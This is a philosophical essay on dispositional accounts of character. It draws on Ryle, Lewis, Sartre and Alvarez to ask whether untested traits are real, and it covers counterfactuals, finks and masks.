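# Dispositional accounts of character: what one would do as well as what one does

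## Dispositions, traits and abilities

A dispositional account of character describes a person by what they would and could do, as well as by what they have done. Aristotle thought of courage and the other virtues of character as dispositions to act and feel in certain ways, and most philosophers who write about character still treat honesty or cruelty as something a person has even when it isn't showing. The best-known modern statement of the account is by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Alston (1971) observed in *Dispositions and Occurrences* that the contrast between what a mind is disposed to do and what is going on in it has occupied philosophers ever since Ryle drew it.

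Dispositional accounts claim that a true description of someone's character must include what they would do and could do in circumstances they have not met, as well as their record, meaning everything they have done, said, thought and felt so far. This claim is stronger than the familiar advice not to judge people by their public conduct. If it is correct, even a perfect diary that included every secret wish would leave out part of the person's character.

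### A glass that nobody strikes

Suppose a wine glass stands in a cupboard for thirty years until somebody melts it down. It was fragile the whole time, even though nobody ever knocked it and it never broke. Fragility is a disposition, meaning a property of being such as to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. Those circumstances are the disposition's stimulus conditions (here, a sharp blow), and the response is its manifestation (here, shattering). Ryle (1949) wrote in *The Concept of Mind* that to call glass brittle is to say that it would fly into fragments if anything struck or strained it, and that a pane may be brittle without this ever happening.

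A glass and a steel cup that have stood side by side on a shelf have behaved in exactly the same way, yet the glass is fragile and the cup is not. They seem to differ because of things that have not happened to either, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls "a mysterious way for objects to differ". Much of the mystery goes once we identify the basis of the disposition, the underlying state that gives the object that disposition. The basis of the glass's fragility is its molecular structure, which is there the whole time and which a physicist could study without breaking the glass. The philosophers Prior, Pargetter and Jackson define a basis as the property that, together with the stimulus, is enough to cause the manifestation, or to give it a certain chance of happening if the disposition is probabilistic. Philosophers widely agree that some dispositions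 have a basis distinct from themselves, but they dispute whether all do. The usual candidate for an exception is the charge of an electron.

Ordinary words for dispositions seldom specify the conditions involved. The word "fragile" contains no reference to blows or shattering, and it is hard to say exactly what it covers. The stimulus conditions may also include twisting and shaking, and the manifestations may include cracking or splintering. A more exact phrase, such as "disposed to break in response to a blow", covers less than "fragile" does. Words for character are imprecise in the same way.

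### From glass to people

A character trait is a lasting feature of a person, such as honesty or cowardice, that shows in conduct, thought and feeling. A shy woman reading at home does nothing shy, but she is still shy because, at a party full of strangers, she would hang back, say little and wish she had stayed at home. The party provides the stimulus conditions, and these responses are the manifestations. Ryle's human example was the smoker, who need not be smoking now but is prone to light up when not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. Even this simple habit has exceptions in its stimulus conditions that everyone understands but hardly anyone would think to list.

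Having a trait such as honesty requires more than a glass needs to be fragile. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* sets out the traditional view, on which an honest person is disposed to tell the truth to all sorts of people when asked. Someone who is truthful with her friends but regularly lies to her parents and teachers does not qualify. The disposition must also last, so a soldier who has been courageous for years does not stop being courageous overnight. Traits involve feeling as well as action. Courage, for example, is partly a matter of being as afraid as the situation warrants and no more. However, a trait allows for exceptions, which the fragility of a glass, on the simplest account, does not. A person who lies once may still have a generally honest character. Some psychologists doubt that many people have traits this broad.

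If traits allow exceptions, a single act is weak evidence that a person has or lacks a trait. Ryle overlooked part of this. He took the statement that a man boasted from vanity to mean that he boasted and that, whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration, he does what he thinks will win it. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, points out that a person can act from vanity once or twice without being vain, and that people also act out of character. The correction seems right, because a motive explains one act, while a trait is a standing feature of the person, and it takes more than one boast from vanity to make someone vain. Philosophers dispute how much more it takes, and whether a trait must have shown itself at all.

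The basis of a trait is far less clear than in the case of glass. Presumably it lies in the person's brain, or in their settled desires and beliefs. Ryle was suspicious of looking for such a basis behind conduct, because he thought philosophers had invented hidden mental events to explain what people do in plain view. Alston replied by distinguishing what a word for a mental state means from what the state itself is like. The statement that a man believes his boss is coming to dinner may mean no more than a set of if-then statements, for example that if he wants to please the boss, and knows that the boss likes Scotch and that there is none in the house, he will buy some. But something going on in the man may still make those statements true. One can therefore accept Ryle's account of what trait words mean and still expect traits to have a basis.

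### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if somebody had dropped the glass, it would have shattered". Nobody dropped the glass, so we can't check this by looking at what happened. The usual account, which owes most to the philosopher David Lewis, is based on other possible situations. In its simplest form, given in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in the possible situation most similar to the actual one among those where its "if" part is true. For the glass, this is a situation in which a hand slips but the glass, the stone floor and gravity are the same. It doesn't matter that the glass would survive landing on a mattress, because adding a mattress changes more than is necessary. Similarly, "If the cashier had given Anna too much change, she would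 have handed it back" is true if Anna hands it back in the situation where the cashier miscounts and everything else, including her upbringing and finances, is as close as possible to what it was. Philosophers disagree about what makes one situation more similar than another, and about how closely dispositions and counterfactuals are tied together, since a fragile glass in thick packing would survive a blow but is, most of them think, still fragile.

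### One way of showing, or many

Ryle called a disposition single-track if it shows itself in nearly the same way every time, so that one counterfactual can describe it. For example, brittle things would break and smokers would smoke. He thought such dispositions were useful as a first model but misleading after that, because most of the dispositions that matter in describing people can show themselves in indefinitely many ways. Later writers call these multi-track.

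Ryle's example was Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. He observed that to convey her particular kind of pride, Austen had to show what she does, says, thinks and feels in many different situations. A formula such as "she tends to do this whenever that happens" would not have been enough. Elizabeth shows her pride when she refuses Mr Collins and when she stands up to Lady Catherine de Bourgh, and a reader who knows her well could say how she would show it in scenes Austen never wrote. Similarly, knowing that a man is greedy lets us predict a whole range of actions, at table, in business and over a relative's will, whereas knowing that he smokes cigarettes lets us predict roughly one sort.

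*Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* offers a bank account as a comparison. A bank balance sums up a large system of interlocking if-then statements: the bank will honour payments up to a certain amount, charge a certain rate, and release banknotes from its machines on request. It does not describe the contents of a box in the vault. A trait word similarly sums up a great deal, and Alston allows that for some trait words no finite list of if-then statements would give the full meaning.

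Ryle may even have drawn the line between single-track and multi-track dispositions in the wrong place. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that a glass's fragility is itself multi-track, since the glass may break because someone hits it with a spoon, drops it, or sings at it in a high soprano. She argues that no single conditional captures this. If the conditional is "it would break if a hammer hit it", then a glass that breaks on the kitchen floor has not manifested its fragility, which is absurd. If the condition covers every kind of stress that ever breaks a fragile thing, the conditional is false of many fragile things, because moving a vase to a warmer room could stress it without harming it. Vetter then extends the argument to blows alone, which vary in force. If she is right, a trait differs from brittleness in how varied its manifestations are, and Ryle's single-track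 model fits hardly any dispositions.

*Vetter on multi-track dispositions* (2025) objects that Vetter never settles when two apparently unrelated dispositions count as tracks of a single disposition. This problem matters more for people than for glasses. One can point to a single molecular structure behind the various ways a glass breaks, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a person, and it is fair to ask whether truthfulness about money and truthfulness about love affairs are one trait or two. Someone who has seen only one track must assume that it belongs with the others before drawing any conclusion about them.

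The variety is useful, though, because one track can serve as a check on another. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will hold, but keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps the lifebelts in view. What he says, even to himself, is one manifestation of what he believes about the ice, and here the rest of his conduct outweighs it.

### Tendencies and abilities

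An ability is what an agent can do if it tries, whether or not it is inclined to. Most adults are able to murder, since they have the strength to push a stranger off a railway platform and know what would follow, but very few have any disposition to do it.

In a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle distinguishes "can" from "tends to" by what each entitles a hearer to expect. Someone who says that a dog can howl warns the hearer not to count on silence, while someone who says that it tends to howl when the moon shines tells the hearer to expect howling. "Tends to" therefore implies "can", but not the reverse. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, add that people can have abilities without the corresponding dispositions, and dispositions without the corresponding abilities. A person may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet but have no disposition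 to do so, and many people are disposed to miss their first deadline, which nobody would call an ability.

That last case seems to contradict Ryle only because "can" has two senses. Anyone who can spell can also misspell, but spelling is a competence, while misspelling is what Ryle calls a liability. People who tend to miss deadlines can miss them in the second sense, which takes no skill. "Ability" is best kept for competences. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact analysis of ability, and defining it as what people can do if they try is difficult to apply to people who cannot bring themselves to try.

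An ability, like a trait, involves more than what a person has actually done. Ryle imagines a soldier who hits the bull's eye and asks whether it was luck or skill. If it was skill, the soldier could get on or near the target again even if the wind strengthened and the range changed. The evidence for skill would be his further shots, his past record and the advice he gives the man next to him. A drunken chess player may happen to make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, but spectators will put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he cannot explain this one. In both cases, the question is what the person could do in slightly different conditions.

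The evidence for an ability is often different from the evidence for a tendency. If a man has been peaceful for forty years, that is good evidence of how inclined he is to violence but very little evidence of whether he is capable of it. The two are still connected when we judge character. A man too weak to hit anybody does not count as gentle merely because he never has, and his restraint is evidence of his character only if he could have done otherwise. This is one reason the claim includes what a person could do as well as what they would do.

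### Deciding whom to trust

Ryle remarked that people constantly want to talk about what can be relied on to happen as well as what is happening. He compared statements of dispositions to season tickets, because they license whoever holds them to travel from one fact to another. For example, if the treasurer is honest and the cash box is open, one can conclude that the money will still be there tomorrow.

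Suppose a club must choose between two candidates for treasurer who have both looked after small sums faithfully. The members worry about what each would do if deep in debt and in sole charge of a large account, a situation neither has faced. If the dispositional claim is true, the candidates may already differ in character, and the members can be right or wrong about it. If character were only a person's record, the candidates' matching records would give them the same character, and any difference in what they would do with the money would be a difference in something else. Employers and parole boards face the same difficulty, as do people who have watched an AI system only in trials and must decide what to entrust to it.

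The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Chester who wants to molest children and would do it if he thought he could get away with it. He never does, because there is a police station across the street from the playground. His conduct towards children may match that of a man with no such desire, and a parent who relied on it would be badly mistaken about him. A person's full record includes what he has felt, so Chester's desires are part of his, and his case alone does not prove that character goes beyond the record. It does show that harmless behaviour is weak evidence of character when the same circumstance, here the fear of being caught, has been present throughout.

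People who have to judge someone's character have some evidence of what that person would do, because readiness for a situation that has never arisen can show in present behaviour. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen the runaway donkey or planned for it, but he is ready for it, and this shows in how he handles the controls on an empty road. Some people, however, fake such signs. Ryle noted that someone who fakes a skill is called a "charlatan" and someone who fakes a motive a "hypocrite". A charlatan will usually fail when he has to do the job, but a hypocrite may well pass every test that he knows is a test.

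## Whether a trait must ever have shown itself

An unbroken glass is still fragile, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no actual behavior seems necessary for an object to have its dispositions. This is less obvious for people. Some philosophers think a man can be brave without ever having done anything brave, while others think he must have shown his bravery somehow, if only in a thought or a feeling.

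### The argument from unequal opportunities

During the German occupation of France, the people of the small town of Le Chambon took in fugitive Jews, at obvious and severe risk to themselves. In *Virtue and Heroism*, Annas (2015) gives them as an example of heroes and hopes anyone would accept it. Without the war, most of them would presumably have lived quietly, and a visitor might have noticed nothing that set them apart from people in other towns.

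The argument for counting traits that have never shown themselves starts from this kind of luck:

1. People do not get equal chances to show what they are like. Most never have to decide whether to hide a fugitive, and many never face serious danger at all.
2. Two people could have the same record, private thoughts included, and still respond differently to the same new situation.
3. Since the situation is the same for both, the difference in their responses comes from a difference in them.
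4. Words such as "brave" and "cowardly" are for differences of this kind, because we use them to explain what people do and to predict what they will do.
5. A complete record therefore leaves out part of a person's character.

The argument requires only that two people with identical records could differ in what they would do, even if perhaps no two people have ever had identical records. This seems possible, because two people who have thought and done all the same things may still have different brains. Chance is more of a complication, because if people respond partly at random, two exactly similar people might act differently by luck. The argument should therefore be about people who would differ reliably, such as one who would nearly always open the door to a fugitive and one who almost never would.

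In *Traits of Character* (1970), the philosopher Richard Brandt describes a man who has led a sheltered life and never faced danger. The man may still be courageous. If somebody asked whether he was, the sensible answer would be that we don't know, and that answer makes sense only if there is something to know. The philosopher Christian Miller makes the same point about heroism, which someone may have without ever meeting the emergency that would bring it out.

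*Against Reductivist Character Realism* attributes to Miller, and criticises, the view that a trait is a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires, so that anyone who has the cluster necessarily has the trait. A woman might be disposed to notice when strangers are in trouble, to want to help them more than she wants to be safe, and to believe that helping is up to her. If heroism consists of dispositions like these, she can have all of them before she ever has occasion to act on them.

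### Traits as summaries of past acts

*The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) describes and builds on the English philosopher Stuart Hampshire's 1953 view that a trait word sums up what someone has done so far. For Hampshire, to call a man generous is to say that "generous" is "so far the right word to summarize the general trend" of his conduct and thinking. The speaker must have studied him for a long time and be able to point to actual incidents. People who disagree about him can settle the matter only by weighing some actual incidents against others, so what he would have done in other circumstances is irrelevant. One mean act does not refute the description, because the description concerns a trend. Nor is the description a prediction, although it normally implies that he is still the same.

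In *Virtue as a Trait*, Miller calls this the summary view and contrasts it with a conditional view and a dispositional view. Roughly, the conditional view takes a trait to be a set of true if-then statements, and the dispositional view takes it to be the property of the person that makes those statements true.

The psychologists Buss and Craik turned the summary view into a research method. For them, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period of observation Mary has done more arrogant things than the norm. In their model case, an observer follows two people for a week and counts the dominant acts of each. To choose which acts to count, they asked undergraduates to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down five things those people had done that showed their dominance. Panels of judges then rated how well each of a hundred acts exemplified dominance. Forbidding someone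 to leave the room was a clear case, and walking ahead of everybody else was a marginal one. The method is attractive because an observer can check everything in it.

The summary view has trouble with people who have had no opportunities. If we count only acts, a clerk who has never been in danger and a soldier who has run away from danger twenty times both score zero for bravery. Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, avoids this result by making the degree of a trait depend on how often, and how strongly, someone responds in the relevant way across a representative set of situations. The soldier's rate is then zero out of twenty, but the clerk has no rate, because he has faced no dangers. We can give him one only by asking what he would do if he met a representative set of them. Brandt had attacked an earlier account of Alston's as a version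 of the summary view. In the later paper, at least, Alston disagrees with that view, because he adds that ascribing a trait also means claiming that something more or less stable in the person is responsible for the pattern.

A defender of the summary view could reply that the clerk is neither brave nor cowardly. That is consistent, and some people will find it natural. The defender will find it harder to explain why a summary of the past should be any guide to the future. Altshuler (2016) argues in *Character, Will, and Agency* that if a trait is just a pattern of past behaviour, we have no reason to expect it to continue unless some further mechanism produced the past acts and makes similar ones more likely.

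Buss and Craik accept part of this. They say that calling a woman dominant does not explain why she took charge after an accident, and that her genes or social roles may explain it. They claim only that counts of past acts predict counts of future ones, much as an insurer's tables predict claims. *A theory of traits* criticises their approach for explaining nothing and for treating every trait as behavioural when some are partly or wholly mental. Leaving the explanation to other researchers is a reasonable enough division of labour, but it concedes that something in the person produces the acts. The remaining disagreement is about whether the trait word refers to the acts or to what produces them.

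In the Whole Trait Theory of psychologists William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme, as *Against Reductivist Character Realism* describes it, a trait has two halves. One is the spread of a person's states over time. Someone might be highly generous at some moments over two weeks and only moderately generous at others, and still be more generous on the whole than a friend. The other half consists of the goals, interpretations and other mental processes that produce this spread. Fleeson and Jayawickreme hold that each half implies the other. This causes little trouble for generosity, since people have chances to be generous nearly every day. With heroism, however, the second half can exist without the first, because a person may have the goals and ways of seeing things for forty years without their producing any heroic state.

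Those who think traits explain conduct risk giving empty explanations. The philosopher John Doris, in *Character and Consistency*, warns against explaining that a man acted in a certain way because he has dispositions to act in that way. Miller looks instead for the beliefs and desires underneath. McGinn, in *Character and Consciousness*, goes further and argues that traits are not dispositions. He takes them to be inner causes of what people do and feel, and denies that calling someone brave says what they would do in given circumstances. He compares it to calling a bridge sturdy or a tree leafy. The bridge is a poor example, because a sturdy bridge is presumably one that would bear a heavy load, and an engineer can say so before anything has crossed it. Still, a trait of the kind McGinn has in mind could certainly exist without having shown itself.

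### Sartre and the unwritten tragedy

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre took the opposite view, arguing in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) that a man is "nothing else but the sum of his actions". He had in mind people who console themselves for disappointing lives by saying that they lacked the leisure to write good books, or never met anyone worthy of a great love. They credit themselves with talents and affections that their history does not show. Sartre replied that there is no love apart from the deeds of love, and that Racine's genius is the series of his tragedies. He asked why anyone should credit Racine with the capacity to write another tragedy when he did not write it. Similarly, Sartre held that a coward makes himself one by giving way. He did not think that one act settles the matter, since he judged a person by their total commitment.

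The idea that abilities exist only in their exercise cannot easily account for someone who has an ability but is not using it. After *Phèdre* in 1677, Racine wrote no play for about twelve years, and then he wrote two more tragedies, *Esther* and *Athalie*. In 1680 he could still write a tragedy and his tailor could not, although neither was writing one. Alston points out that a man may be an excellent pistol shot but hardly ever shoot, because he has no pistol or no interest in shooting.

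Sartre's complaint about excuses is fairer, but a dispositional account does not help the people who make them. It implies that there is a fact about what a man would have written with more leisure, and for most would-be authors that fact is probably unflattering. Some of Sartre's remarks also concern knowledge more than character. He says, for instance, that he cannot prove he loves a friend enough to give up a sum of money for him unless he has done it. That may be true, but there could still have been a fact about how much he loved his friend before he gave up the money.

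Sartre's deeper reason is freedom, since he thought that a coward can always give up cowardice and a hero can always stop being a hero. If so, nothing in either of them now determines what they will do next, and two people facing the same danger differ only once they choose. This would undermine the step in the argument from unequal opportunities that places the difference in the people beforehand. It would also make it hard to rely on anybody. Yet in the same lecture Sartre says that he will count on comrades committed to a common cause, in a party whose movements he knows, just as he counts on a train to run on time. That confidence seems to require something lasting in the comrades.

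### Having a state and winning the crown

Aristotle distinguished having virtue from using it, while Sartre tends to treat the two as one. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the highest good lies in using virtue rather than in having it, since a man can have virtue and achieve nothing with it, as when he is asleep. He adds that the crown at the Olympic Games goes to those who compete rather than to the finest and strongest people, because the winners come from among the competitors.

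Having a trait is different from deserving credit for it. If the strongest man in Greece stayed home from the Olympic Games, he was still the strongest, but nobody owed him a crown. Similarly, even if a frustrated author really had talent, he has not earned the admiration he would have earned by writing the books. A person can therefore accept much of what Sartre says about credit while denying that character consists only of deeds. Blame for vices that have never shown themselves raises further questions.

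Aristotle is less help on whether a trait must ever have shown itself. His example of the sleeping man shows only that someone can have a trait without showing it at that moment. In Book II he says that people become brave by doing brave things, as they become builders by building, so the sleeper has presumably had plenty of practice. On this account, a man who has never practised would not normally be brave, but that does not rule out his being brave. Practice might be the only way people in fact become brave without being part of what bravery is, just as most people learn to swim only by getting into water.

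### Brave, or only capable of it

Maria Alvarez argued in 2017 that a person must have manifested a character trait to have it, whereas a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On her view, someone who has never acted, thought or felt bravely is at most capable of bravery. Private thoughts and feelings count as manifestations. Her claim is much milder than the summary view, because she holds only that a trait requires some manifestations, not that it is nothing more than a collection of them.

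Brandt's sheltered man has never faced physical danger, but he may have told a powerful uncle an unwelcome truth, or lain awake working out what he would do in a fire and found that he worried more about the neighbours' children than about himself. He is therefore not yet a counterexample to Alvarez's thesis. To test the thesis, we have to suppose that he never did, thought or felt anything of this kind, and many people would hesitate to call such a blank man brave.

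One objection to Alvarez comes from self-discovery. A woman who has never been in danger drags a driver from a burning car and says afterwards that she never knew she was brave. She seems to have found out something that was already true. Alvarez can answer that the woman has found out what she was capable of. This answer suits someone who does such a thing once, to everybody's surprise and her own, and never does anything like it again. It is less convincing if she keeps acting that way for the next ten years, because her friends will then probably say that she had been like that all along. McGinn would doubt that the discovery happens, because he thinks that one's own character never comes as a revelation. But his main example is his own impatience, which he says he feels all the time, and a trait that has occasion to show itself every day is a poor guide to one that shows only in rare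 emergencies.

The answer also leaves out what made the woman go. Suppose a second passer-by, just as strong and just as close, stayed on the pavement. He was also capable of pulling the driver out, in the sense that he could have done it if he had tried, so "capable" describes both of them.

A second objection concerns a person's first brave act. If the woman was not brave until the fire, then bravery did not lead her to the car, although we ordinarily think that brave acts come from bravery. Alvarez has a good reply. An act can be brave even if the agent does not yet have the trait, which follows from her point that a person can act from vanity once without being vain. Aristotle thought that learners do just acts before they are just, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes doing a virtuous action from acting virtuously, which requires the right kind of character.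 Fruh (2025), in *Moral Heroes*, goes further and tries to explain heroism without virtue.

So a first brave act does not prove whether the trait was there already. Suppose that by her fifth rescue everyone agrees that the woman is brave. Either something in her has changed since the first rescue, or only the number of rescues has. If something in her has changed, for example if she now wants to help more than she fears getting hurt, it seems that another person could be in the same condition without having rescued anybody. If only the number has changed, the view is hard to distinguish from the summary view and has the same difficulties with prediction. Alvarez could say that the trait requires both the inner condition and the history, but then she needs to explain what the history adds.

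According to the third objection, if scientists found the basis of bravery, as they have for the fragility of glass, they could look for it in someone who had never shown any bravery, and might reasonably call her brave if they found it. Alvarez thinks that traits also differ from physical dispositions in their bases, so she need not grant that bravery has a basis of this kind. A defender of her view could add that the scientists would have to start with people who already counted as brave because of what they had done, thought and felt. Finding the same basis in someone else would show that she resembled those people, but perhaps not that she was brave.

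But this defence applies equally well to glass. Scientists learned what makes glass fragile by studying glasses that broke, yet nobody concludes that an unbroken glass with the same structure is merely capable of fragility. If people are different, the reason must be how we use words for character, because the science would be the same in both cases.

### What someone could never bring themselves to do

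Bernard Williams's *Moral Incapacity* (1993) is about things a person cannot do because of their character. We sometimes say, usually as praise, that a woman couldn't betray a friend. If she couldn't lift a piano, she would fail when she tried. But she could easily phone the police and give them her friend's address, and she will not try because of what she cares about. In Williams's account, a person may conclude "I can't" after thinking the matter over, and this conclusion is both a decision and a discovery about herself. Altshuler connects this with Williams's wider view that a person's projects and desires make up their character, so nobody can decide on a course that none of their projects or desires supports.

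Something similar may have been true of the people who sheltered refugees at Le Chambon. Fruh reports that moral heroes often don't see their acts as extraordinary and frightening choices, as other people do. Someone who feels that she could not send a family away may decide quite quickly.

Incapacities of this kind are hard to fit into a record of what someone has done. In an ordinary life, nobody asks the loyal woman to inform on her friend, and the idea may never occur to her. Nobody asks her neighbour either, who would do it for a promotion. Neither ever informs on anyone, so their records are the same on this point. Alvarez could reply that the woman's loyalty must have shown itself in other ways, and very often it will have. But Alvarez's fallback description does not work here. It makes some sense to say that an untested man is at most capable of bravery, but none to say that an untested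 woman is at most capable of being unable to betray a friend. Either she could bring herself to do it or she couldn't, and it seems odd to say that this becomes part of her character only when somebody asks her.

### The disputed premise

Opponents of unshown traits reject different steps of the argument. Sartre denies that the difference between two people exists before they act. Buss and Craik deny that trait words explain anything. Michael Dummett gave the example of Jones, a man who died without ever meeting danger, and questioned whether there has to be any fact about what such a man would have done. Alvarez's thesis requires none of these denials. She can grant that one person would open the door and the other would not, that the difference lies in them, and even that it explains what happens when someone knocks. But she must reject the premise that this difference is already a difference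 in their traits.

Whether a trait must ever have shown itself is partly a choice about words. "Brave" can work like "veteran", a description a person has to have earned, and few people would call a man brave if he had spent his life safely in a library. It can also work like "fragile", which can describe a glass that has never broken, and just as few would say that he lacked courage. English allows both uses, which may be why each side finds its own examples so convincing.

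But whichever words we choose, a person who would open the door still differs from one who merely could. Doris observes that when we ascribe a trait to people, we expect certain behaviour from them, and a family looking for somewhere to hide needs to know what to expect. If Alvarez is right, the family should not call the untested householder brave, but it still has good reason to ask whether he would let it in. A description of him that left this out would be missing something about what he is like. So even if her thesis is true, character can include what a person would do, as long as we let "character" cover more than the traits a person has already shown. This does require that there be a fact about what the householder would do.

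## What makes it true that someone would have acted differently

The family looking for somewhere to hide needs it to be true, before they knock, that the householder would let them in. On the simplest theory, that is all there is to his being disposed to let them in. Philosophers call this theory the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to do M in circumstances S if and only if x would do M if S obtained.*

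The words "if and only if" mean that the two halves are either both true or both false. On this analysis, a fragile glass is one that would break if struck, and an irascible man is one who would get angry if provoked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who endorsed the analysis. It is attractive because it makes dispositions no more mysterious than counterfactuals. Most philosophers who work on dispositions now think it is false, because they have found cases in which one half is true and the other is not.

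### Finks

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a machine he called an electro-fink. When a conductor touches a dead wire attached to the machine, the machine detects the contact and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but it is dead while nothing touches it. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, so the wire is live but would not conduct if a conductor touched it. A fink is anything that creates or removes a disposition at the moment the stimulus arrives.

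One doubt about the example is that a slow machine would let the live wire conduct for a moment before going dead, while an instantaneous machine would make the example too fantastic to prove much. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replied that many dispositions take time to manifest. For example, the wire's disposition to deliver enough current to electrocute somebody takes time to manifest, so the reverse-cycle machine can be a fast circuit breaker that cuts the current before it kills.

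An emergency can work like the electro-fink. Suppose a ship's steward has always put his own safety first. A fire breaks out with children below deck, and within seconds the sight of the smoke changes what he cares about, so he goes down and brings them up. If the fire changed him, he was not brave the day before, even though it was already true that he would act bravely in a fire. The passengers are then wrong to say that the fire revealed his courage, because the fire produced it. A first rescue may similarly have changed the woman who pulled a driver from a burning car and went on doing such things for ten years, although her friends think she had always been like that. A deliberate test of character can also change the character it is meant to measure.

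One might object that not everybody would respond to a fire as the steward did, so something about him must already have been different. Hájek argues this way about the wire in *Minkish dispositions*. Other wires might not respond to the machine, so this one is disposed to conduct when touched, although it is not live. By the same reasoning, the steward was disposed to act bravely in a fire but was not brave. That seems a good description of him, and it implies that "brave" cannot simply mean "disposed to act bravely in danger".

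In the reverse cycle, a disposition would vanish when tested. If a treasurer's honesty would vanish at the sight of an open safe, hardly anyone would call him honest now. Yet Lewis thought a glass could be fragile even if it would toughen when struck. In his clearest example, a sorcerer who likes a glass will instantly cast a spell to make it sturdy if anyone strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it, and it is exactly like every other glass from the same production line, so it must be as fragile as they are.

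The treasurer differs from this glass because the change would come from inside him. Sungho Choi argues that an object is not fragile if it has an inner property that would toughen it as soon as anyone struck it, though several philosophers disagree. Choi's view seems right for honesty, whether or not it is right for glass, since much of being honest is keeping one's scruples when the money is within reach. The treasurer's case would be like the sorcerer's if thieves planned to slip him a drug that would destroy his scruples as soon as he got the keys. He could then be as honest today as any of his colleagues.

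### Masks and mimics

Mark Johnston in 1992 and Alexander Bird in 1998 described cases in which a disposition remains but something stops it from showing. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow because the packing absorbs the shock, though the molecular structure of the glass is unchanged. An antidote may save someone who has swallowed poison without making the poison any less poisonous. Johnston called such things masks, and Bird called them antidotes. They are very common. Michael Fara, quoted in *Teleological Dispositions*, gives the example of someone who is disposed to fall asleep when tired but is kept awake by street noise.

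Suppose that a brave man is drunk when a fire starts, and that he gets no further than the bottom of the stairs. That evening, it was false that he would act bravely if there were a fire. But it would be odd to conclude that he stopped being brave when he got drunk and became brave again when he sobered up. The drink masked his courage. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, also treats drunkenness as an inner state that can interfere with what a person is able to do, while Choi denies that anything inside a thing can mask its dispositions. Turyn seems right about drink, which can stop a man from acting on his concern for other people without changing that concern.

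A mask may also be partial. Turyn mentions a lid on a cup of tea, which keeps in most but not all of the heat. Similarly, a half-drunk man might shout a warning without going upstairs. A disposition can also fail to show itself without being masked. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. So if a man with a reputation for courage hangs back once, he may not be brave, something may have masked his bravery, or he may be the sort of person who nearly always goes in but this time did not. An onlooker would see the same thing in each case, and so could not tell from this one failure whether the excuse "I wasn't myself" was true.

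A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In an example Lewis credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, the Hater of Styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears somebody strike it. The dish would end up broken if anybody struck it, but it isn't fragile. The counterpart for courage is a frightened soldier whose sergeant will shoot anyone who turns back. He would advance under fire if ordered to, and a distant observer might take him for a brave man. Lewis also described Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very large brother is neither weak nor peaceful. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible for this belongs to the brother.

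Whether a response has to come about in the usual way depends on the disposition word. As Lewis pointed out, HIV kills indirectly, by damaging the defences against other infections, which then kill the patient. We still call it a lethal virus. "Honest" and "brave" are more like "fragile", because someone who hands back money only because a policeman is watching has not acted from honesty. "Dangerous" is closer to "lethal", because a man who would always send friends to beat up his enemies is dangerous even if he never hits anyone.

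### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought he could repair the simple analysis by requiring the basis of the disposition to stay in place. His version, simplified, is that x is disposed to respond in way M to stimulus S if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and x kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause x to respond in way M. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings, so the glass's molecular structure counts but its being near a sorcerer does not.

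Requiring that the object keep the property underlying its disposition deals with finks. The live wire on the reverse-cycle machine would conduct if somebody touched it and it kept the free electrons that make it live. The sorcerer's glass would break if it were struck and kept its structure. The dead wire has no such property to keep until the machine supplies one, and the steward had no courage to keep until he saw the smoke.

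Only B should be held fixed. If we held fixed everything about the glass, it could not bend, vibrate or pass on a shock wave, so it would not break. Likewise, if we held fixed everything in the steward's mind, he would never notice the fire. Lewis also required that B be the whole cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned. Suppose the steward had always cared about other people's children but lacked resolve until the fire gave it to him. His concern for children would then be only part of the cause of his going below, so Lewis's account correctly implies that he was not yet brave.

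Masks and mimics are harder for Lewis. The wrapped glass would keep its molecular structure when struck and still not break, and the drunk man's concern for other people may be unchanged. Lewis answered that we should describe the stimulus and the response more carefully. A poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it *without the antidote*, and to be fragile is to be disposed to break *by a certain direct and standard process*. He suspected that this approach and talk of masks were only different ways of describing the same cases.

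The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension in Lewis's position. To show that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, Lewis relied on the principle that things exactly alike in themselves have the same dispositions. But the wrapped glass may be exactly like, in itself, an unwrapped one that is plainly disposed to break if struck. Lewis therefore cannot easily say that the wrapped glass lacks that disposition and has only a more complicated one. Hájek avoids the tension by giving up the principle. He says that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light but an identical match in a vacuum is not.

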